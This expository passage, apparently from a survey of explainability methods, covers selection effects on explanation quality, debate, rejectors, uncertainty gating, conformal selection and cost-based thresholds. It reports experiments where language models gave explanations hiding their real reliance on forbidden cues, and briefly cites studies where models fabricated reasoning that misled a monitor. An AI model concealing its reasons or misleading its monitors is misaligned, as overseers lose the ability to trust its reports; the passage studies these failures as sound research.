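| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Each value is an average distance above the mean. Under these assumptions, having more candidates gives the reader a better explanation but also increases the overestimate. The score of the highest-scoring candidate out of 100 is too high by 1.77 on average, even though the scorer is unbiased on each candidate.

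Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. Anyone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed. In their simplest example, quoted in the online introduction *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) replaced some of the numbers but kept the finding that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. For explanations, the overestimate is therefore worst when all the candidates are about equally good.

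The remedy is to shrink each score toward the mean:

$$\hat q_i=\mu+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(s_i-\mu)$$

In the example with ten candidates, the fraction is one half, so a winning score of 2.18 becomes 1.09. An evaluator can estimate the error variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ by scoring the same explanations twice on independent evidence, such as two sets of passages, and taking half the variance of the differences between the two scores.

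If every candidate's score is equally noisy, shrinkage changes the number shown to the reader but not the choice of explanation. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A candidate that scores 2.0 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.5, while one that scores 1.2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 0.96, so the second is the better choice despite its lower score.

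The right mean to shrink toward depends on the case, because cases differ in difficulty. On a hard case where candidates average −2, the highest of ten scores would average 0.18, while the true quality of that explanation would average −0.91. Shrinking the score by the same fraction toward an overall mean of 0 would give 0.09, which makes a poor explanation look average. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) attributes to Smith and Winkler, can avoid this by estimating each case's mean along with the overall mean.

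A simpler method is to score the chosen explanation again on new evidence. Choi and colleagues chose the best of 25 descriptions of each neuron using one set of passages, then rescored the chosen descriptions for 100 neurons on another set. The scores fell by only 0.04 on average, a small drop compared with the average score of about 0.6. This check only removes errors that change with the evidence. A scorer that consistently overrates a certain kind of explanation will still overrate it on new evidence.

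### When the scorer rewards plausibility

A consistent preference for plausible explanations gets a different result from more candidates. Suppose the scorer measures plausibility perfectly, and plausibility has a correlation of $\rho$ with truth among the candidates for one case. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and the relationship is roughly linear, the winner's averages relative to the mean are

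$$\mathbb{E}[\text{plausibility}^*]=m_n,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{truth}^*]=\rho\,m_n$$

If plausibility and truth have a correlation of 0.2, the most plausible of ten explanations is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in plausibility but only 0.31 above it in truth. For the most plausible of 100, the figures are 2.51 and 0.50. If the correlation is −0.2, the most plausible explanation becomes less true on average as the number of candidates grows. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between acceptance and factual accuracy. If that correlation held among explanations of the same question, the best of ten by acceptance would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in accuracy.

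The correlation can be negative when an honest explanation reveals something undesirable. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) created such a situation in *Truthful or Fabricated?* by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve algebra problems and explain its steps, with a prompt that included the solution and an instruction not to use it. They chose the best of 16 responses with a reward model, a general scorer trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, rather than a purpose-built filter. Among correct responses, those that disclosed using the solution got lower rewards on average than those that didn't.

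Selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the forbidden solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Many of the additional correct answers were probably good solutions that the reward model recognized, so the higher accuracy alone doesn't prove that the model relied more on the forbidden solution. Selection must also have raised accuracy when the model was given a solution to an unrelated problem instead, because the advantage from having the forbidden solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points.

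A second experiment gives clearer evidence. The model had to avoid relying on stereotypes when choosing a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's occupation. Choosing the best of 16 candidates increased the occupation's effect on the rate of stereotypical answers from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, but admissions of bias rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. When the researchers compared individual responses with and without the cue, the share of unfaithful explanations grew with the number of candidates in both experiments.

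The reward model receives only the text, so it can't detect whether an explanation omits the real reason. Ferreira and colleagues gave it some of the missing evidence. They removed the cue (the solution or the occupation) and reran the model that had given the explanation. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used the cue, then scored the response.

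This worked better when they added the sentence only if the original answer was also the one the cue pointed to. With this condition, selection closed 41% of the gap to a model without the cue in the algebra experiment and 71% in the pronoun experiment. Without the condition, the figures were 9% and 32%. A changed answer is a noisy signal because a language model can give different answers for reasons unrelated to the cue.

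The correction mostly leads to selecting fewer responses that relied on the cue, rather than more responses that honestly admit relying on it. It also requires someone to know which cue to remove.

The choice of reward model matters too. The researchers also trained the language model on high- and low-scoring responses instead of selecting among finished ones. The share of unfaithful explanations in the pronoun experiment rose from 14% to 25% with one reward model and fell to 10% with the other. A scorer's preference for plausible text can evidently do serious harm in one system and little in another.

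### When persuasive arguments helped

Selecting for persuasiveness can sometimes lead people or models to the truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with difficult questions about science-fiction stories. A judge who had not read the story chose between two answers after seeing arguments from language models that had read it. In debate, two models defended opposing answers. In what the researchers call consultancy, one model defended a single answer, which was wrong half the time.

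The researchers made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions and keeping the one that a language model rated most likely to convince the judge. The model was not given the correct answer. With more versions to choose from, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Selection increased the persuasiveness of single advisers more when they argued for the wrong answer, whereas in debates it helped the side with the right answer more.

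In the earlier formula, adding an opponent seems to have made the correlation between persuasiveness and truth positive. An opponent makes a misleading argument less convincing by pointing out what it omits, and makes a weak argument for the right answer more convincing by challenging the alternative. The researchers suggest another reason for the result with single advisers. Training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers.

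The table gives judges' accuracy when every argument was the best of 16.

| Judge | No argument | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Even a persuasive adviser helped people on average, despite being wrong half the time. But the human experiment compared debate with a single adviser and did not vary the number of candidates. The evidence that more selection helps in debates therefore comes from language models acting as judges.

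The result depended partly on verified quotations. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Language-model judges became less accurate in both settings when they saw only the arguments, without quotations. They did better with quotations alone than with both, so the free-form arguments mostly helped the wrong side. Without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story that made the wrong answer correct.

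The judges favored longer arguments even when they were worse, so it mattered that transcripts were limited to 900 words. The researchers also had language-model judges assess every debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, because some favored a particular position. More capable judges did better, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds.

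Khan, Hughes and colleagues note that an earlier study with the same kind of task found no benefit from debates between language models. In their own study, the main difference between the judges and the debaters was that the judges hadn't read the story. It is less clear whether debate would help a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning, or whether it would work with models that are deliberately deceptive.

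Later evidence on single explanations is mixed. The justifications in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati's experiment seemed to help slightly, but nobody had selected them for persuasiveness. Ferreira and colleagues did select for persuasiveness, and their results look more like those with a single adviser. They also cite two studies from 2025 in which language models trained under a monitor that read their reasoning fabricated reasoning that misled it.

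An explanation of a model's behavior usually comes without an opposing explanation or any evidence comparable to a verified quotation. A system could generate both. For example, one model could argue that income caused a loan refusal and another that the applicant's surname did, and removal tests on the loan model could supply the evidence. A scorer that reads only the two arguments would still have to judge them by how convincing they are.

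## Withholding explanations below a threshold

The best of several candidate explanations can still be poor. If its estimated reliability falls below a threshold, the system can show nothing or use more computation to try to produce a better one. This requires a reliability score that takes little enough computation to run on every case, and a rule for setting the threshold.

### Replacing cheap feature scores that look unreliable

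Exact Shapley values are too slow to compute for everyday use, so a developer may train a model to predict all the feature scores in a single pass. Such an explainer is fast but sometimes badly wrong. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a pizza review that a classifier labeled negative. A slow reference method picked out the words "not amazing" as a reason, but the fast explainer missed them and wrongly picked out "Better than".

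The researchers tested two ways to detect such cases. One is to train the fast explainer $k$ times with different random seeds and measure how much the copies disagree. If $\phi_i^{(j)}(x)$ is the score that copy $j$ gives to input $i$ of a case $x$ with $d$ inputs, the uncertainty is essentially the average variance:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\text{Var}\big(\phi_i^{(1)}(x),\dots,\phi_i^{(k)}(x)\big)$$

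One method uses 20 copies of a model, all trained on the same data. Another trains a separate model to look at the case and predict how far the fast explanation will be from a slower one. The 20 copies can all make the same mistake, much as repeated samples from one language model can. The error predictor can at least learn where such shared mistakes occur, because it trains on measured errors.

The user chooses a coverage, such as 80%, and the system sets the threshold so that the 80% of cases with the lowest uncertainty keep their fast explanation. The remaining cases get a weighted average of the fast scores and slower ones:

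$$\phi(x)=\lambda\,\phi_{\text{fast}}(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{slow}}(x)$$

If the fast score for income is 0.30, the slower score is 0.50, and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the reader sees 0.45. The researchers divide cases into groups of similar uncertainty and choose the $\lambda$ that works best for each group.

Averaging helps because the slower method also makes errors. It estimates Shapley values from a limited number of random samples, and on two of the four datasets its scores were less accurate than the fast ones. Replacing the fast scores with the slower ones increased the error on those two datasets, while averaging them reduced it.

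The table gives the mean squared distance from a reference explanation that takes much more computation, for all fast explanations and for the half with the lowest uncertainty.

| Task | All cases | Half with the lowest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
| Predicting how widely people share a news article | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.11 | below 0.07 |
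| Detecting toxic text | 0.032 | below 0.007 |

The gains are large on two tasks and fairly small on the news articles. On the two text tasks, the learned error predictor ordered cases almost as well as someone who knew the true errors. But a low error shows only that an explanation agrees with a slower method's, not that it is faithful. The reader always gets an explanation, which is sensible when the only problem is limited computation, but the system cannot withhold one when the slow method fails too.

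### A rejector trained on labeled explanations

Stradiotti and colleagues built a rejector called REX, which withholds the prediction along with the explanation. REX is a simple classifier trained on explanations labeled for quality. Its inputs are an explanation's feature scores and measurements of the explanation's faithfulness and stability.

People who label explanations can also flag individual features whose scores look wrong. REX uses these flags to create extra training examples. If a person accepts an explanation but flags the score for age, a slightly different score for age should not change the verdict. REX therefore adds copies of the explanation with small random changes to that score. For a rejected explanation, it changes the scores that nobody flagged.

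The researchers suggest two ways to set the threshold. A bank whose staff can handle 15% of applications by hand could choose the threshold that rejects 15% of explanations. Alternatively, if 30% of the labeled explanations are bad, the bank could reject 30%. Neither rule accounts for what a reader loses by seeing a bad explanation or missing a good one.

On five benchmark datasets with simulated quality labels, REX had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.99. The researchers then tested it on human ratings. They trained a model that uses five features, such as the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position, to estimate the chance that a football shot results in a goal. They computed feature scores for 1,050 shots from the Italian league and recruited 175 people who play and watch football. Each participant saw 30 shots, each with a diagram of the players, the model's estimate and an arrow for each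 feature. Every explanation got five ratings.

Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how consistent each explanation was with how they would explain the estimate themselves. Explanations with an average rating below 3 counted as bad.

REX's AUROC on these ratings was 0.64, compared with 0.46 for the model's confidence in its prediction. REX did better than chance, but a filter based on it would still show many bad explanations and withhold many good ones.

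The gap between 0.64 and the benchmark results probably comes from how the researchers made the simulated labels. Those labels follow a fixed rule that uses only the feature scores and measurements REX receives. On a dataset about reoffending, for example, an explanation counts as plausible only if both sex and race have a score of zero. A classifier can learn that rule easily, and REX's AUROC there was 0.99. A football fan's rating also depends on the diagram of the shot, which REX doesn't see, and on the fan's own opinions.

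Even 0.64 may overstate how well the filter would perform in everyday use. The researchers removed careless participants and then explanations with widely differing ratings, which left 718 of the 1,050 explanations. A working system can't remove contested explanations before filtering, and those are presumably harder to classify. The rating question also measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Filtering before the explanation exists

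REX can judge an explanation only after the system has computed it. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the decision earlier, using the uncertainty of the prediction. They call the uncertainty that comes from a lack of relevant training data epistemic uncertainty, and they estimate it from the disagreement among several versions of a model:

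$$U(x)=\text{Var}_m\big[f_m(x)\big]$$

Here $f_m(x)$ is the probability that version $m$ gives to the predicted class. This takes especially little computation with a random forest, because it already averages the predictions of many decision trees. For some other kinds of model, the researchers train a random forest on the same data and use the disagreement among its trees as a substitute.

The idea is that the training data do not determine the prediction well where the trees disagree, so a small change in the case may alter which features matter. Depending on the threshold, the system can apply a more thorough explanation method to such cases or leave them unexplained.

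To test the second option, the researchers took 500 cases from each of three datasets, on wine quality, bean types and rice varieties. They added ten levels of random noise to each case, which made 5,000 noisy cases per dataset, and computed feature scores with SHAP. An explanation counted as good if the feature rankings with and without noise had a Kendall's $\tau$ of at least 0.7, which means that at least 85% of the pairs of features stayed in the same order.

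The table shows the results when the gate deferred the most uncertain half of the cases. The second column follows from the figures Mikriukov and colleagues report for the gate.

| Dataset | Good explanations without the gate | Good explanations among those shown | Share of good explanations withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 43% |
| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

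On rice, no other way of choosing half the cases could have done better. On wine, the gate helped much less. Even when it deferred 90% of the cases, 7% of the remaining explanations were bad. Uncertainty varied less from one wine to another than from one bean or rice grain to another, so it was less useful for choosing which cases to defer. The researchers attribute this to the subjective quality ratings in the wine data.

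These results may overstate how well the gate works, because noise both increases uncertainty and disturbs the ranking. Part of the gate's measured success therefore comes from detecting the noisiest copies, which is easier than telling apart two ordinary cases. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because among cases at the same noise level, those with high uncertainty still had clearly less stable explanations.

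The benefit also depends on the model and the explainer. With a neural network and LIME, deferring half of the cases raised the average $\tau$ on beans from 0.64 to 0.69 but lowered it on wine from 0.75 to 0.73. Deferring half of the cases does cut the number of model runs to about 51% of what explaining every case would take, because LIME runs the model 5,000 times per explanation in this setup, while measuring the network's uncertainty takes 50 runs.

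The researchers argue that the gate selects faithful explanations as well as stable ones. In a removal test that replaced the highest-scored features with typical values, predictions with low uncertainty changed much more than those with high uncertainty. This evidence is weaker than it looks because predictions with low uncertainty tend to be far from the average. Typical values may move them a long way even when the feature scores are poor. Removing randomly chosen features from the same cases would have provided a better comparison.

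### Prediction confidence as a substitute

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's confidence in its predictions also predicts the quality of its explanations. If it does, most systems could use the confidence score they already have instead of training a separate rejector. Results for uncertainty gating suggest that it might, but Stradiotti and colleagues found that it does not.

Prediction confidence ranked explanations with an AUROC of 0.62 on the breast cancer surgery benchmark, 0.58 on income and 0.24 on telling sleep from wakefulness. The last figure is far below chance, so the explanations of confident predictions tended to be worse. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.76, close to REX's 0.77 on the same data. But a developer would need labeled explanations to find out that the score should be reversed, and could use those labels to train a rejector instead.

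A model may predict accurately and confidently from a shortcut, a feature that has no legitimate connection to the outcome. A faithful explanation of that prediction will look wrong to an expert.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) reports an audit of models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a user's request. For one model, Laya, Brom took 1,000 requests per language and ranked the words in each request by how much removing a word lowered the probability of the chosen option. He then removed the words cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and plotted the probability. A small area under this curve means the probability fell quickly, so the ranking had found words that mattered.

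The correlation between the model's confidence and this area, which is smaller for more faithful explanations, was weak to moderate, and its sign varied. For one version of Laya in Portuguese, the correlation was −0.38, so more confident decisions tended to have more faithful explanations. After further training, it was +0.25, so more confident decisions tended to have less faithful ones. In English, the correlations for two versions were −0.13 and +0.09.

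The further-trained model classified a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York with a probability of 99.7%, and a single word accounted for nearly all of that probability. It classified a Portuguese request for calendar notifications with a probability of 99.99%, but removing any one word made no difference because the remaining words were enough. The two probabilities are almost identical, even though only the first decision depends on a single word.

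The calendar example also shows that a large area doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is bad, because the area is large for any ranking when several words carry the same information. Brom's other measure avoids this problem by comparing a ranking with every other possible ranking of the same request. With that measure, confidence and faithfulness correlated positively in all four tests on Laya for rankings based on exact Shapley values, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.25. The changing sign may therefore be partly an effect of the first measure, but the relationship is still too weak to use for selecting explanations. Confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 across the models in the audit.

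The table sets these findings beside the results of uncertainty gating.

| Test | Signal | What counts as a good explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty gating | Disagreement between trees | Noise barely changes the ranking | 73.5% to 100% good when half are shown |
| REX, three of the benchmarks | Prediction confidence | Faithful, stable and plausible | AUROC of 0.24, 0.58 and 0.62 |
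| REX, football study | Prediction confidence | People rate it 3 or higher | AUROC of 0.46 |
| Audit of Laya, removal of words | Probability of the chosen option | Removing the top words lowers the probability quickly | Correlations from −0.38 to +0.25 with the area |

Prediction confidence and disagreement between trees are different signals. Suppose every tree in a forest gives a loan applicant a 55% chance of repaying. The prediction has low confidence, but the trees agree perfectly, perhaps because only about half of such applicants repay. If half of the trees give another applicant a 95% chance and the other half give 15%, the average is still 55%, but the variance is 0.16. Prediction confidence is the same for both applicants, so only the disagreement between trees shows that the second prediction is poorly founded.

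When confidence is very high, however, disagreement must be low. If the average probability is $p$, the variance can't exceed $p(1-p)$. An average of 99% therefore limits the variance to about 0.01, so a gate based on disagreement will usually let very confident predictions through.

The difference in quality standards probably explains more of the conflict. Suppose every tree has learned to refuse applicants because of their surname, as in the earlier example. The trees agree, and a little noise in the other entries doesn't change the ranking, so the gate passes the explanation as good. REX's standard would rate it as bad because it is implausible, even though it is faithful.

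None of the three studies tests both signals against the same standard, so this account remains a conjecture. For now, disagreement between models seems a reasonable predictor of whether feature scores are stable, at least where the disagreement varies enough from case to case. Prediction confidence should not decide which explanations people see unless someone has checked that signal on labeled explanations from the same system.

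### Limiting the share of bad explanations

The methods so far fix how many explanations to show, but not how accurate they are. An auditor may instead want to fix the accuracy, with a guarantee that no more than 10% of the explanations she reads are wrong.

Choosing the lowest threshold at which 90% of the explanations shown from a labeled sample are correct tends to pick one that did well on that sample by chance. Brom measured this effect for thresholds on answers. In 147 of 190 evaluations, thresholds chosen this way did not reliably reach the target accuracy. Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only if a statistical lower bound on its accuracy is high enough, reliably reached the target in all 190.

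Conformal selection deals with the problem differently. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed it for tasks such as shortlisting job applicants or potential drugs. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad items among those selected:

$$\text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of bad explanations shown}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of explanations shown})}\right]\le q$$

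A guarantee that holds on average over all cases wouldn't be enough, because it can fail for the cases that are selected. Jin and Candès give the example of a search for molecules that act against HIV, where only 3% of the candidates were active. They used standard conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one at least 90% of the time, and selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". The 90% guarantee held over all molecules, but nearly all the errors were among the few selected for follow-up, about 80% of which were inactive.

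Conformal selection requires $n$ labeled explanations and a confidence score for each. The score can come from any of the methods described so far. For every new explanation $j$, the system counts the bad labeled explanations that score at least as high. With $y_i=0$ for a bad explanation, a version of the method for good and bad labels uses the p-value

$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ y_i=0\ \text{and}\ c_i\ge c_j\}}{n+1}$$

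A small p-value means that few bad explanations score as high as this one. The system then sorts the $m$ new p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

It shows the first $k$ explanations and withholds the rest. This second step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries when testing many hypotheses at once.

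Suppose an auditor has 99 labeled explanations, 40 of them bad, and 10 new ones. She accepts a false discovery rate of 10%, so the limit at rank $k$ is $0.10\,k/10=0.01k$.

| Rank | Bad labeled explanations that score at least as high | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Yes |
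| 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 29 | 0.30 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 34 | 0.35 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 39 | 0.40 | 0.10 | No |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 5, so she sees five explanations. A rough calculation shows where the 10% comes from. If the new explanations resemble the labeled ones, each has at most a 5% chance of both being bad and having a p-value of 0.05 or less. Ten new explanations would therefore include at most 0.5 such bad explanations on average, which is 10% of the five she sees. The full proof also has to account for the cut-off depending on the new p-values.

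Tightening the bound to 5% would reduce the number of explanations she sees from five to two, out of ten. Relaxing it to 20% would add only one to the original five.

The bound applies to the average share of bad explanations over many batches, so a single batch in which one of five explanations is bad (20%) doesn't violate it. A batch in which the system shows nothing counts as 0%. If half of the batches were empty, the bad share in the other half could average 20% while the overall average stayed at 10%.

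A poor confidence score doesn't invalidate the bound, but it makes the filter less useful. If every explanation had the same score, all ten p-values would be 0.41 and the auditor would see no explanations. A small labeled sample also makes the filter less useful. With 99 labels, no p-value can be below 0.01. If she had 1,000 new explanations instead of ten, at least 100 would need a p-value of 0.01 before the system could show any of them at the 10% level.

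In *Conformal Alignment* (2024), Gui, Jin and Ren use the same approach to decide which outputs of large models to trust, including answers to questions and automatically written radiology reports. To label each radiology report as acceptable or not, they used CheXbert, a program that identifies the findings in a report, and they acknowledge that its scores can differ from human evaluations. The bound therefore limits the share of reports that CheXbert would reject, which may differ from the share a radiologist would reject. Similarly, if the labels for explanations measure plausibility, the bound doesn't cover explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

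### When the new cases are different

*Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) states that the labeled and new data must be jointly exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the 99 labeled and ten new explanations would have been equally likely. The auditor could have met this condition by drawing all 109 at random from one pool and then choosing at random which 99 to label.

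Suppose the lender starts offering mortgages, and the explainer is often confidently wrong about them. Each new explanation now has a 20% chance of being bad and still scoring above the cut-off, instead of 5%. On average, two of the ten will then be bad and pass. If the system still shows five explanations, about 40% of them will be bad. The p-values may be the same as before, because the calculation uses the new explanations' scores but not their labels.

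Brom's results for answers suggest that such failures are common. A threshold chosen on English text to give 95% accuracy among accepted answers did so in only 8 of 51 other language settings. A threshold chosen on clean text missed its target when the text contained ordinary typing errors. When he tested thresholds on new items from outside the original data, even the methods with statistical bounds failed in two of six cases.

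Choosing a new threshold from recent labels can help. In a stream of requests where the number of typing errors rose and fell, Learn then Test with a new threshold for each period missed the 95% target in about 1% of periods, but it needed labels for a third of the requests. After one kind of lasting deterioration, it still missed the target in 37% of periods.

Labeled and new explanations can fail to be exchangeable even when the underlying cases haven't changed. If the system shows the best of 25 candidates for each new case, but people labeled single, unselected explanations, selection will inflate the new scores and make the p-values too small. The labeled explanations have to go through the same selection. Dropping contested explanations from the labeled set, as in the football study, causes a related problem if the new set still contains them. If an auditor's labeled examples all involve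 faults that people have already found, the auditor has no guarantee for new kinds of faults.

### A guarantee about the words in an explanation

A different conformal method controls how much of an explanation is missing. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Li and Huai, 2025) applies it to medical questions. An explanation here is a set of words from the question that were essential to the answer. A language model gives every word an importance score from 0 to 1, and the system shows the words that score at least $1-\lambda$.

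Annotators had marked the words they considered essential in light of a reference explanation. For each labeled question, the loss is the share of these marked words that the system fails to show:

$$\ell=1-\frac{\text{marked words shown}}{\text{marked words}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ adds words and never increases the loss. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ at which the average loss on $n$ labeled questions is at most $\alpha-(1-\alpha)/n$. Subtracting $(1-\alpha)/n$ allows for the new question, whose marked words are unknown. If the questions are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new question is at most $\alpha$.

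So the system is guaranteed to show, on average, at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the words that annotators would mark. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of irrelevant words, so showing the entire question would satisfy it. In one example, the system showed six words, four of which the annotators had also marked ("lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting"). The guarantee also doesn't cover faithfulness, because the annotators marked words that justify the answer rather than words that influenced the model.

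The guarantees that Li and Huai tested were also loose. They set $\alpha$ to 0.45 and 0.8, which allows the system to miss 45% or 80% of the marked words on average. In one test at 0.45, the measured loss was 0.44. On one dataset, the system showed about three words per question at $\alpha = 0.45$. An explanation that may omit almost half of the essential words is hard to call correct, although Li and Huai conclude from this result that fewer than three words can provide correct explanations.

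The method also has a robust version for questions with ambiguous wording or typing errors, which can break exchangeability. This version assumes that noise has replaced at most $d$ words with others from a known list of synonyms. It gives each word the highest importance score that the word gets in any version of the question these replacements allow. This can only add words to the explanation, so the guarantee still holds after any change of the assumed kind. In tests with noisy questions, the ordinary method often exceeded its permitted loss, while the robust version stayed within it and showed only slightly more words. The guarantee doesn't cover misspellings that aren't on the list or questions on unfamiliar medical subjects.

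## What selection saves the reader

An explanation takes time to read and, for a careful reader, more time to check against the case. It also draws the reader's attention away from other things. Selection can reduce all three burdens, but reading time is the easiest to calculate.

Suppose the auditor in the earlier example needs two minutes for each of her 100 explanations. (A 500-token description takes about a minute and a half at an ordinary reading speed.) Reading all 100 takes 200 minutes and gives her 60 correct explanations, or 3.3 minutes per correct explanation. The filter shows her 50, of which 45 are correct, so she spends 100 minutes, or 2.2 minutes per correct explanation. Reading the 50 withheld explanations would take another 100 minutes and add only 15 correct ones, at 6.7 minutes each.

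Checking an explanation can easily take longer than reading it. If comparing an explanation with the case file takes ten minutes, reading and checking all 100 takes 20 hours, and the filter saves ten hours. If the auditor also stops checking the explanations that pass, she saves another 500 minutes but accepts all five confident errors.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which larger explanations led to slower responses and lower satisfaction.

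Explanations take up readers' attention, and eye tracking can measure some of this. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who received explanations of an AI's advice spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. Their acceptance of the advice and their confidence in their decisions did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that the explanations reassured participants and replaced their own checking.

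### A threshold based on costs

These costs can determine how reliable an explanation should be before a system shows it. Let $B$ be the benefit of reading a correct explanation, $H$ the harm from reading an incorrect one, and $c$ the cost of reading, all in minutes and compared with working without the explanation. If the explanation has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected value of showing it is

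$$V(p)=pB-(1-p)H-c$$

The reader pays $c$ in either case. Showing the explanation is worthwhile if $V(p)>0$, which means

$$p>\frac{H+c}{B+H}$$

Suppose a correct explanation saves the auditor ten minutes of investigation, an incorrect one leads to 30 minutes spent on a false lead, and reading takes two minutes. The threshold is then $32/40=0.8$. Other values for these times give quite different thresholds.

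| Benefit if correct | Harm if incorrect | Reading cost | Minimum reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 30 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 90 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 30 | 6 | 0.90 |

When errors are harmless, an explanation that is probably wrong can still be worth two minutes of reading. If reading an explanation takes more time than even a correct one is worth, the threshold exceeds 1 and the system should show nothing.

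With $B=10$, $H=30$ and $c=2$, the auditor would lose a net 800 minutes by reading all 100 explanations, because 40 of them are incorrect. Reading only the filtered 50 would save her a net 200 minutes. But the threshold applies to each explanation, not to the average of those shown. Although 90% of the 50 are correct, the lowest-ranked might have a reliability of only 60%, and she would lose eight minutes on average by reading an explanation that unreliable.

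The rule therefore needs calibrated scores. Explanations scored 0.9 save four minutes each on average if 90% of them are correct, but waste four minutes each if only 70% are, even when the scores rank the explanations perfectly. A good ranking can identify the best half, but it doesn't establish whether that half is worth reading. Conformal selection works without calibrated scores, but it limits the average share of errors rather than testing whether each explanation is expected to save the reader time.

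The formula assumes that the reader believes whatever the system shows. Suppose the auditor can instead spend three minutes on a check that catches 80% of incorrect explanations and never rejects a correct one. The expected harm of an incorrect explanation falls from 30 minutes to six, but reading and checking take five minutes, compared with two for reading alone. The threshold becomes $11/16$, or about 0.69. Above a reliability of 0.875, the check takes more time than it saves. The system could therefore withhold explanations below 0.69, recommend a check for those between 0.69 and 0.875, and show those above 0.875 without one.

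The time readers spend on an explanation also varies from case to case. In the experiment behind *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, and they paid more attention to explanations that surprised them. An explanation of an expected result probably takes little time because people barely read it, but it probably also has little benefit. Harm is often the hardest quantity to estimate, because a missed fault in a model may cause damage that nobody can sensibly express in minutes of an auditor's time.

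### Savings inferred without readers

There is a precedent for this kind of threshold in programming tools. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code when a programmer pauses. They derived that it should hide a suggestion if the programmer's probability of accepting it is below

$$P^*=\frac{\text{verification time}+\text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time after rejection}-\text{editing time after acceptance}}$$

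The numerator corresponds to $c$ and the denominator to $B$. The formula has no separate term for harm, so it includes no penalty for a bug that the programmer accepts and never notices.

The researchers could not estimate most of these quantities well. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in verification time. So they predicted only acceptance and hid suggestions that scored below a fixed threshold.

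A test of the system used records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions. One setting would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. With random hiding, that share would have been about 78%, because programmers rejected most suggestions. The system could also have avoided generating 12.9% of the suggestions.

A stricter setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Their formula also seems to subtract too few of the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden. Of every 100 suggestions, programmers accepted 22.5, and the filter would have hidden about 4.6 of those, or one in five. That leaves 17.9 accepted out of 47.1 shown,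 an acceptance rate of 38%.

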